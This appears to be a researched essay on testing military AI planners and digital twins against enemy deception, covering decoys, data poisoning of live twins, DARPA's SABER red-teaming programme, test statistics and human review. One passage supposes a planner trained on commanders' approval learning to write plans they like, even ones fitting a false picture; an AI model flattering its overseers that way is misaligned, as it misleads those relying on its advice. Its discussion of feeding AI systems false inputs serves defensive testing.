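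In *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning*, a 2024 study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues tested whether a more accurate simulator produces a better planning aid. They used the records of one exercise in which troops with laser weapons cleared a training village house by house. They built a simple simulation of the same battle and varied how far soldiers could see, how fast they moved and how often they hit their targets. For each group of settings, they fitted a straight line that predicted the remaining time from the number of houses secured. They then compared the accuracy of these predictions with how closely the simulated soldiers' routes matched the real ones.

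More realistic movement correlated with better predictions, but only weakly. The correlations were highest when the measure of realism counted where soldiers went and almost ignored when. Heslinga and colleagues leave open whether the relationship is strong enough to help anyone build a simulator. The study used the same exercise to judge both the realism of the movement and the accuracy of the predictions, so it can't show that the result would hold for another battle. The paper also gives the exercise's length as 20 hours in one place and nine in another, which matters because the aid predicts duration. The aid was far simpler than an AI planner, and the simulated enemy moved at random.

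In *Cyber Physical Systems Executing in Real Time (CyPhER) Forge* (2026), a call for proposals, DARPA asks for digital twins of aircraft that learn from flight-test data as it comes in. Testers will score the twins partly on flights that the builders haven't seen. Each twin must also give the uncertainty of its predictions, and it will score badly if it is confident and wrong. The twins must absorb new data within 24 hours in the first development phase and within ten minutes in the second. DARPA aims to cut the number of test points an aircraft needs by a factor of ten. It expected companies to start work in the last quarter of 2026, so these are still targets.

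An enemy can distort measurements of his own forces far more easily than measurements of the strain in an American aircraft wing. If his tanks drive slowly whenever drones are watching, engineers will calibrate the simulated tanks to be too slow. He can also keep his best decoys in storage until the war starts. A digital twin may therefore model friendly forces very accurately and enemy forces poorly, and a single accuracy figure for the whole twin won't show the difference.

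### Varying the simulator when nobody knows the right settings

Domain randomisation means varying a simulator's settings widely so that a system does not depend on any one of them. If nobody knows how often the enemy's decoys will fool a thermal camera, testers can set the rate at 10% in one run, 50% in the next and 90% in another. The variations don't have to be realistic, as long as they stop the system from relying on quirks of the simulator.

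TNO tested how variety in simulated training pictures affects software that recognises four kinds of military vehicle in photographs. The researchers trained it on 800 simulated pictures of each vehicle, varying the backgrounds, distances, viewing angles, paint and equipment. They then reduced the variety in one respect at a time and tested the software on real photographs, where every reduction made it perform worse. This is good evidence for variety in training a sensor, but the variations didn't include decoys. The type of software TNO used responds more to shape than to surface texture, which helps it cope with artificial-looking training pictures. This could also make it easier to fool with an inflatable tank of the right shape, although TNO didn't test that.

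AI can also generate varied training scenarios. In *EdgeAgentX-DT*, Ray (2025) trained software agents to manage a simulated military radio network of 20 moving nodes. One generative model produced patterns of interference, and another produced sequences of events, such as a jammer switching on and a node failing 20 seconds later. For comparison, Ray trained a version of the system in the same digital twin on a limited set of scenarios that mostly repeated conditions already observed.

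The generated disruptions worked better than the limited scenario set. In one test they raised the network's throughput to about 8.5 megabits per second, compared with 7 for an earlier system with no twin. The limited set improved on that earlier system by only about 10%. Agents trained on it were also less able to cope with an unfamiliar mix of jamming and node failure, though Ray gives no figure for this.

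Probably only the agents with limited training had never seen the mix. The event generator had learned from sequences that included jamming combined with node failures, so the other agents had very likely practised something similar. The comparison supports training on more kinds of disruption, but it doesn't show that the agents could handle a kind that neither version had trained on. All the results are simulated, including the behaviour of the "real" network that the twin copied, and the paper labels one learning curve "hypothetical". The agents manage radio links and don't draft courses of action.

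Deception exposes a basic weakness in domain randomisation, which is that it normally favours whatever works best on average over the chosen range. Return to the commander with one reserve, and suppose again that the enemy uses decoys in 70% of his southern attacks. Let d be the chance that a decoy triggers a report of northern armour. After one such report, the chance of a northern attack is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7d + 0.03).

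Sending the reserve north is the better choice only if the chance of a northern attack is above two thirds, which requires the enemy's decoys to work less than 60% of the time. If testers vary this success rate evenly between 10% and 90% and the planner can't observe it, the planner's best policy on average is to act as if the rate were 50%. The chance of a northern attack is then about 70%, so the planner learns to send the reserve north. This is the wrong response to an enemy whose decoys work 90% of the time, because the chance of a northern attack is then only 58%. Testers can reduce this problem by scoring the planner separately on the worst part of the range, provided that the range includes the success rate the enemy can really achieve.

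### Adding real examples and real equipment

A few real examples can supply details that the simulator leaves out. TNO's recognition software had trouble when the number of vehicle types rose from four to 15. With simulated pictures alone, one version scored 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1 that covers both finding a vehicle and naming it correctly. Adding two real photographs of each type, 30 in all, raised the score to 0.56. With 24 real photographs of each type, it reached 0.76. The simulated pictures still helped then, but less than when there were fewer real ones.

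TNO also inserted simulated objects into real sonar recordings to train software that looks for unexploded bombs. When the software received the data as images, it found physical dummy bombs almost as well as simulated ones. When it received the same kind of data as patterns of frequencies, it did much worse on the physical ones. The size of the gap therefore depended on the data format as well as the quality of the simulation. A planner may show a similar effect if testers give it tidy map coordinates and the army later gives it radio messages.

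The strong influence of a few real photographs is also a risk. If 30 real pictures can raise a score by two thirds, a few pictures of scenes the enemy staged might do considerable damage. TNO collected its photographs from the internet, where anyone can post them. For a planner, the real examples would be records of past battles, which are few and all show behavior the enemy chose.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real equipment to the simulation, as the Redstone team did with its missile-warning sensors. In the second phase of its aircraft programme, DARPA wants an AI test agent to choose manoeuvres for a real experimental aircraft, update the twin from the results and choose again, under human supervision. It allows at most one human intervention for every ten manoeuvres. Using a real aircraft directly addresses errors in timing and physics, because its responses are not simulated.

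The relevant hardware for testing an AI planner is the equipment that supplies its information. A useful test would show pictures of decoys to the army's real cameras, run the real recognition and fusion software on the output, and send the reports over real radios with their usual delays. The planner would then receive the errors that this equipment actually makes. Such a test can still leave out deception if the testers type "enemy tank company" into the system by hand. Even with every component in place, the test is limited by the quality of the decoys the testers have built.

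### Learning after deployment

Calibration and randomisation both assume that testers can deal with the gap before a system enters service. Behdin and colleagues argue that this is often impossible and that learning systems should keep learning in use, provided they still receive a signal of how well they are doing. Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests computer code, receives this signal each time a programmer accepts or ignores a suggestion. Its developers used the signal to update the model every 1.5 to 2 hours. After one reported improvement, it showed 21% fewer suggestions and programmers accepted them 28% more often. Lyft's system for matching drivers to passengers also learned in use, and it brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue.

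These results are impressive, but Cursor handled over 400 million requests a day, while a planner might be used in a few battles a year, with outcomes that are hard to interpret. Commanders' decisions to accept or reject its recommendations would provide faster feedback. A planner trained on that feedback could become very good at writing plans that commanders like, including plans that fit a false picture they already believe.

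An enemy can also teach the planner. Suppose it judges a source by counting how often its reports have proved true. A standard rule estimates the chance that the next report is true as

(true reports + 1) / (all reports + 2).

After 18 reports, all true, this gives 19/20, or 95%. An enemy who controls the source can send 18 true reports about things that don't matter, which does him little harm, and then lie about where he will attack. A planner that had stopped learning before deployment wouldn't have developed this trust, but it also wouldn't learn from its first mistake.

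Frequent updates also make earlier test results outdated. Before releasing its system worldwide, Lyft tested it in experiments that switched between the old and new methods. An army can't sensibly alternate planners during a battle, but it could repeat the deception tests on each new version before deploying it.

### When false data enter the twin

A live digital twin needs new data to stay accurate, but the enemy can use that data to feed it a false picture. If the planner relies on the same data, the test will contain the same error as the plan and won't reveal it. This is how the plan to send the armoured reserve north could score 90% in rehearsal when its real chance of success against a southern attack was 20%. Updating the twin every minute wouldn't help, because the new photographs, though accurate, would still show decoys.

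Passing such a rehearsal is evidence that the plan suits the intelligence picture, since the simulator can still catch problems such as a bridge too weak for tanks. But the plan would pass at the same rate whether the northern tanks were real or rubber decoys, so passing is not evidence that the picture is accurate and shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether the tanks are real.

In Ray's radio network, software merges measurements from the network into the digital twin at regular intervals, and may simply replace the twin's values with them. The radios supply these measurements, including their own positions. The system looks for suspicious changes that radios propose to the shared AI model. It also tests each new version of the model in the twin and can restore the old version if performance falls. But if a captured radio has been sending false measurements, the twin may already be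 wrong in a way that makes a bad model look good.

False data can affect a twin's settings as well as its map. A decoy may disappear from the map as soon as a reliable report exposes it. But if the twin has also learned from weeks of staged movements that enemy tanks travel at 15 kilometres an hour, that error will remain in every later rehearsal. Staff who discover a deception should therefore delete the decoy from the map and also check what the twin learned from the false data.

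Three remedies seem worth building into any live twin, although the case for them rests more on logic than on experiments with planners. The simplest is to trace data to their sources. Each object in the twin would have a record of which sensors reported it, when they did so, and which other reports led to those observations. The staff could then remove one source at a time and rehearse the plan again. If removing a single camera changes the recommendation, the commander knows to check that camera's data. For the 179 data sources that fed Maven at US Central Command, this would take 179 reruns. Removing every pair would take 15,931, which is feasible only with a fast simulation. Tracing alone doesn't expose a decoy, because a photograph of a rubber tank can have a perfect record of when and where a friendly drone took it.

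Staff can test a twin by holding back some data and checking whether the twin predicts it, as in DARPA's aircraft programme. The choice of data matters more when there is an enemy. Suppose 20 reports show tanks in the north, but the tanks are decoys. The staff load 15 reports into the twin and hold back five at random. A twin that models the decoys as real tanks will still predict the other five reports correctly, because the same decoys produced them. Holding back a whole kind of evidence, such as road surveillance, is a better test. Real tanks need fuel, so the twin should predict supply trucks on the northern roads. If the held-back surveillance data shows no trucks, the staff have a reason to doubt the tanks. An enemy can send trucks too, but the deception then requires more resources.

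The staff can also keep the rival versions of the situation that they used in rehearsal, and update all of them as reports arrive. In one the northern tanks are real, in another they are decoys, and in a third they are real but will never attack. Each new report raises the weight of the versions that predicted it. The danger lies in tidying up too early. Suppose the decoy version has fallen to a weight of 4%, and three independent reports then arrive that each favour decoys by nine to one. Its weight should rise to

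(0.04 × 9³) / (0.04 × 9³ + 0.96) = 0.968, or about 97%.

If the software had deleted every version below 5% to save computing time, no later report could have brought it back. Keeping rival versions doesn't help if nobody has thought of the right one, but if all the versions keep predicting badly, the staff should suspect that the right one is missing.

### Live exercises and the SABER programme

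A live exercise with decoys covers more causes of the gap than any other method, because real crews get tired, real radios fail, and a human opponent decides where to put the decoys. But it is hard to run enough exercises to learn from the results. Suppose a planner's courses of action succeed 60% of the time without decoys and 20% with them. Testers would need about 23 exercises of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If decoys lowered success only to 40%, they would need about 97 of each. No army will run nearly 200 brigade exercises to test one planner, so live exercises can reveal a severe or surprising weakness but can't measure a moderate one well.

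At Zhurihe, Blue never repeated its attack without the decoys. Organizers would do better to include decoys in a random half of the trials and not reveal which half to the staff or the planner. They could also record how often each sensor misidentified a decoy as a real unit, and engineers could use those rates to calibrate the simulator for thousands of further runs. The enemy can still defeat this method by using a type of decoy that the exercise didn't include.

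SABER, a DARPA programme, is the main public American effort to test military AI against deliberate attack in the field. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, researchers have shown since 2014 that people who control an AI system's input can manipulate it, but mostly under conditions much tidier than a battlefield, so the risks to systems in actual operations remain largely unknown. SABER is meant to create a model red team and establish a process that the rest of the Defense Department can copy. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme of repeated exercises with existing AI systems.

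*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation by the programme's manager (Bastian, 2025), sets out two nine-month series of exercises. In the first, an autonomous ground vehicle tries to reach a goal while the red team tries to slow it down. In the second, an autonomous drone tries to complete reconnaissance or strike missions. The red team may combine physical, electronic, cyber and AI-specific methods, and one slide illustrates this with a decoy beside a camouflaged target. Each series has four experiments, so the team can learn from one before the next.

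The programme scores its red team with

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. A vehicle that averages 20 kilometres an hour undisturbed and 12 under attack has a P of 0.6. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, scaled to be comparable, and the three weights θ add up to 1. The goal is for R to be 40% higher in the fourth experiment than in the first. Including time and cost makes sense because an attack that takes a year to prepare is less of a threat. But R can rise without the attacks doing any more harm. If the weights are equal and P, T and C all start at 0.6, the team can reach the goal by cutting time and cost by 43% each, without slowing the vehicle any further. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the vehicle therefore needs to see P separately.

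In late 2026, SABER was still at an early stage, and the public record contained plans and contracts but no exercise results. DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract in February, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). DARPA's award notice, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, lists a $4.7 million contract for Lockheed Martin, dated 1 February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes taking part in field tests. If the 24 months began with the February contracts, the programme will run until early 2028.

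Even good results would not fully cover AI planners. False sensor data can affect the software that plans the ground vehicle's route, so the first series should show how an error spreads from perception to a decision about movement. But that software only chooses a path for one vehicle. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits the programme to discriminative AI, which classifies or estimates things from its input, and excludes language models, so a planner like COA-GPT is outside its scope.

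## What test results can justify

After testing, an official has to decide whether to approve the planner for staff use, limit it to certain jobs, or prohibit it. The useful comparison is with the staff who would otherwise do the work. If decoys fool a planner 30% of the time, it is worth using if the same decoys fool unaided officers 40% of the time, but not if they fool officers only 20% of the time. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* recommends comparing the same task with and without AI, and lists deception detection as something to measure. It also reports that only about 2% of studies that benchmark AI models concern defence, so officials will seldom find a suitable existing test.

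### What 300 clean runs show

Testers can choose a rule that the planner should never break, such as never committing the armoured reserve on reports that one set of decoys could have produced. Winning every battle wouldn't work as the rule, because even a good plan sometimes loses. If the planner breaks the rule with probability p in each run, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

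(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

A test of 300 runs with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%, and a test of 3,000 runs with no failures is compatible with a rate of up to 0.1%. One failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

The 95% confidence level means that a planner with a 1% failure rate would complete 300 runs without a failure only about 5% of the time. If a developer submits 20 versions that each fail 1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. A buyer therefore needs to know how many versions the developer submitted, and a developer who repairs a failure should restart the count with new runs.

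The runs also have to be independent. COA-GPT's 50 runs, for example, covered only five plans. If 300 runs consist of ten scenarios replayed 30 times each, and every replay of a scenario ends the same way, n is ten and the limit is about 26%.

Even with independent runs, the limit applies only to the mix of simulated conditions that the testers sampled. Suppose one arrangement of decoys always fools the planner and appears in one run in 500. The average failure rate is 0.2%, below the 1% limit, and 300 runs have a 55% chance of missing the arrangement. The formula assumes that each condition is as common in the field as in the testers' mix, but an enemy who discovers the arrangement can use it in every battle, so testers also need worst-case scores.

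Testers can estimate a separate upper limit on the planner's failure rate for each deception they know about. To be 95% confident that the failure rates for 20 deceptions are all below 1%, they need about 600 runs of each without a failure, or 12,000 in total. A fast simulator could run these overnight, but the result wouldn't cover any deception that wasn't tested.

The simulator's own error raises the upper limit further. If that error can shift the outcome by up to 20 points, as in the earlier 20-step calculation, 300 clean runs support an upper limit of 21% in the field. Extra runs can reduce only the 1 point that comes from the limited number of runs. Live exercises avoid the simulator's errors, but ten clean ones still leave a limit of 26%.

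### Validation for a stated use

Validation means checking a simulation against the real world for a stated use, so calling a digital twin "validated" means little without naming the use. A twin may be good enough to compare supply routes even if its trucks are all 10% too fast, because a five-hour route will still be faster than a six-hour one. Validating the twin for that use provides no evidence about how often a thermal camera mistakes a rubber tank for a real one.

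| Job for the planner | What the twin has to get right | Field evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing supply routes | Relative travel times, bridge limits, breakdowns | Timed convoys on several roads |
| Deciding when the reserve must leave | Actual travel times, crew delays, late orders | Practice moves at night and in bad weather |
| Deciding where to send the reserve when the enemy may use decoys | Sensor mistakes, what each side believes, how the enemy reacts | Exercises with hidden decoys and an opponent free to choose |

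In US practice, verification checks that the software does what its designers specified, validation compares it with reality, and accreditation is an official's decision to accept it for a particular purpose. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, calls for all three to be rigorous and continuous, and for statistical comparisons between simulated predictions and physical tests. Validation has to be repeated because a twin that accurately reproduced last year's decoys may be wrong about this year's.

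### Predictions recorded before an exercise

A simple check would make such comparisons much harder to manipulate. Before a live exercise, the team that runs the twin freezes the software, writes down specific predictions from the twin and gives them to someone outside the project. These might include a 90% chance that the reserve arrives within 60 minutes, or a 50% chance that the drone's camera labels the decoys as tanks. After the exercise, the outsider compares the predictions with what happened.

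Recording the predictions first matters because a simulator has many settings. Once engineers know the reserve took 70 minutes, they can slow the simulated tanks or delay the crews until the twin also gives 70 minutes, and the match will look like success. DARPA's plan to score aircraft twins on flights their builders haven't seen guards against the same problem.

This check also makes better use of scarce exercises, because one brigade exercise produces a single win or loss but can test dozens of predictions about movement, sensing and delays. Suppose the twin makes 20 predictions, each with 90% confidence, and 14 come true. If the predictions are independent, an accurate twin would get 14 or fewer right only about 1% of the time. But one rainstorm can delay every column, so the predictions won't be fully independent, and the team would want exercises in different weather before drawing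 a firm conclusion.

Testers should score each kind of prediction separately. If the twin is right about convoys but wrong about decoys, an official could let staffs use the planner for supply routes but require a separate check on the enemy before they move the reserve on its advice. If a known deception that is easy to carry out beats the planner most of the time, the official should reject the planner for that job, even if its average score is excellent. Any permission should name the version tested and lapse when the planner's language model changes.

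### What US rules require

The most detailed US rules on this are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Several of its requirements suit the problem of deception. Testers must keep an independent dataset that the developers never see. This dataset must reflect realistic operations, allow for false or mistaken inputs, and include examples unlike the training data. Testers must also examine the AI model together with its operators and the rest of the system, work out the consequences of possible errors, and describe any emergent behaviour. Testing continues after the system enters service.

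But the manual, as issued in December 2024, does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, so it does not cover COA-GPT or the learned systems it competed against. According to the manual, it will be updated once test procedures for these types of AI mature, and DOT&E announced in March 2026 that it would help overhaul test policy and manuals. DARPA's SABER programme also excludes language models, so neither of the two most relevant American efforts on testing AI against hostile inputs covers the technology that most new planners use.

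Another rule, Directive 3000.09, requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* quotes the directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A planner that only drafts options for a commander is not obviously a weapon, so the directive may not cover it.

The department also has softer guidelines on responsible AI, but projects don't always follow them closely, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), an NPR story on an October audit. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry add that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive testing requirements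 that are not written into law. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance committee for military AI, but by August the department had set up none of them and missed all three deadlines.

### The operational test office in 2025 and 2026

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after scandals over badly tested weapons, to judge independently whether new systems work in realistic conditions. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), limited it to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within seven days. The memo described the functions to be cut as redundant or not required by law and estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year.

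The fullest official account of the effects is *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The remaining staff told the auditors that they had to cover more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months. The civilian posts in GAO's table add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Press accounts of the same audit give a starting figure of 126, without explaining the difference. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year.

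Staff cuts only partly explain why that list shrank. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and that GAO identified no case of a faulty weapon reaching troops undetected. But two of the losses are directly relevant to AI planners and deception. The office closed its directorate for strategic initiatives and emerging technologies, and its staff reported gaps in electronic-warfare expertise. It did build up new units for cyber and space.

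Outsiders can now see less of the office's work. A letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026) complains that all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. The Pentagon says the cuts will save money, while critics expect costly mistakes (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

### How fast to adopt

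The Department of War argues for speed on the grounds that delays put troops at greater risk in battle. Military Times reported that Hegseth, in a November 2025 speech, described the aim as "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". In other words, the department would accept more failed or imperfect purchases so that troops do not have to fight with outdated equipment. In its report, DOT&E supports faster fielding and plans to use data from early versions that troops are already operating.

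Deception strengthens part of this case. An enemy will change his decoys, so a planner that spends two years in testing may enter service prepared for decoys no longer in use. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that wartime updates may have to arrive within hours or days, or the AI will become outdated and the enemy will corrupt it. He suggests training specialists to test updates within combat units, so not every update has to go back to a central facility.

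Kane and Chaudhry agree with much of this. They think many of the old barriers deserved to go, and they want faster, provisional security approval for AI models that change every few months. But a security check tests only whether software endangers the network it runs on. They also want a separate, independent check of whether the software does what the vendor claims, and they would not relax that check to save time. They write that the department now relies on benchmarks supplied by vendors, who have an interest in the results.

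Their best evidence concerns recognition, not planning. In 2024 tests by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven may have improved a great deal since, but no independent body has published a newer comparison. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications during Operation Epic Fury were correct. (Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI.)

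That last point is the most serious objection to learning in use. Staff can learn from a battle only if they find out which reports were false. If a planner sends the reserve north and artillery destroys a company of inflatable decoy tanks, the commander's map may show a victory. The better the deception, the less likely the staff are to discover it, so field experience will teach them mostly about the deceptions that failed. Independent testers can record the true positions beforehand, but field experience is better for learning what the enemy builds next, which testers can't know in advance.

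Several proposals try to keep both. Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay for test centres at universities and federally funded laboratories. These would repeat attacks on each new model version and measure how carefully operators check it at wartime speed. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* suggests letting validated results from development count towards operational testing earlier. War on the Rocks (2025) warned against cutting human testers before automated tools are reliable, because the military could end up with neither. In December 2025, GAO recommended 13 changes, among them more iterative testing, including with digital twins. The department fully agreed with seven, but according to the letter to Hegseth, it had carried out none by August.

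The two sides disagree least about simulated tests. The requirement to adopt new models within 30 days of release leaves time for 12,000 automated runs against known deceptions, provided that an independent team has built the tests in advance and a bad result can stop the adoption. It doesn't leave time for a series of live exercises. A reasonable compromise would let staffs use a new model to draft plans after the simulated tests, but rely on it for riskier decisions only after it has been tested against decoys in live exercises.

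### Human review

Many policies rely on a human to catch the planner's mistakes, but there is some evidence that this can fail. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. In one, a team used Scale AI's Donovan system, running GPT-4o, for an initial plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players realised this after half an hour, but one still deferred to the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

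In the other exercise, student strategists had to respond to a Chinese cyberattack. None of them considered Taiwan, and Donovan didn't raise it. That is weak evidence that the AI narrowed their thinking, because the scenario hadn't mentioned Taiwan and the instructor had noticed the same omission in student proposals since Taiwan dropped out of the news. Wilcox and Metcalf also argue that generative AI's design prevents it from reasoning about unprecedented situations, but one omission by an old model doesn't establish that. They describe their evidence as anecdotal, and neither exercise had a comparison group.

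The first case was also relatively easy for a reviewer, because the players could find the flaw by comparing the plan with resources they knew they had. But a plan based on decoys may fit the available fuel, time and ammunition, and it will match the commander's map. The reviewer then makes the same mistake as the planner and provides little protection.

An ordinary peacetime exercise could badly overstate the value of review. Suppose, as an invented example, that a reviewer catches 80% of plans with internal mistakes, such as too little fuel, but only 10% of plans that rest on a false picture of the enemy. If 90 of 100 bad plans in the exercise have internal mistakes and ten rest on a false picture, the reviewer catches 73. If a deceptive enemy reverses those proportions, the same reviewer catches 17.

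In 2003, US Patriot air defence batteries, running largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry cite a Defense Science Board finding that when the system's assumptions failed, the operators had no way to question its sensor data. They were in the same position as a commander who sees only the fused map, although the system wasn't an AI planner and no enemy had deceived it.

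Software can also shape the reviewer's judgement before the review begins. Annett and Giordano (2026) point out in *Losing the Loop* that AI systems rank and filter what people see, and that commanders may then use the same data to judge an operation's results. *From Reliability to Fit* describes a change in which machines do more to assemble the picture of a situation and people are left to interpret it.

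Chinese proposals to have commanders practise overruling bad advice are aimed at this problem. According to Defense One, *PLA Daily* warned in April 2025 that commanders could become dependent on technology and amplify biases in its training data, and proposed wargames between people and machines as part of the remedy. Later articles suggested that instructors record when an officer overrules a wrong algorithm and have the officer explain why. Asking for the reason is a good idea because an officer who distrusts every recommendation will also overrule all the wrong ones. No published results show that the training works.

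Training can't supply information the officer lacks. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that staff think a problem through before consulting the AI, which should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stick to the first answer one sees. But an officer who starts from the same false map as the AI may well reach the same wrong plan unaided. Review becomes much more useful when the reviewer has a source that the decoys can't fool. In the earlier example, the chance of a northern attack was 59% after three sensors agreed, and fell to 14% when a fourth sensor of a different kind reported nothing.

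Separate sources need people to maintain them, which complicates plans to shrink headquarters. Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, argue for smaller staffs that use AI agents to work faster, while keeping human experts to verify recommendations. The Pentagon's AI office supported the study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI. An exercise could measure whether a smaller staff can still check the enemy picture independently. Organisers could hide decoys on the range, give half the reviewers only the fused map, and give the other half the raw images and a direct line to a reconnaissance unit. If the second group catches many more of the bad plans, the army will know it has to protect those sources when it cuts the staff.
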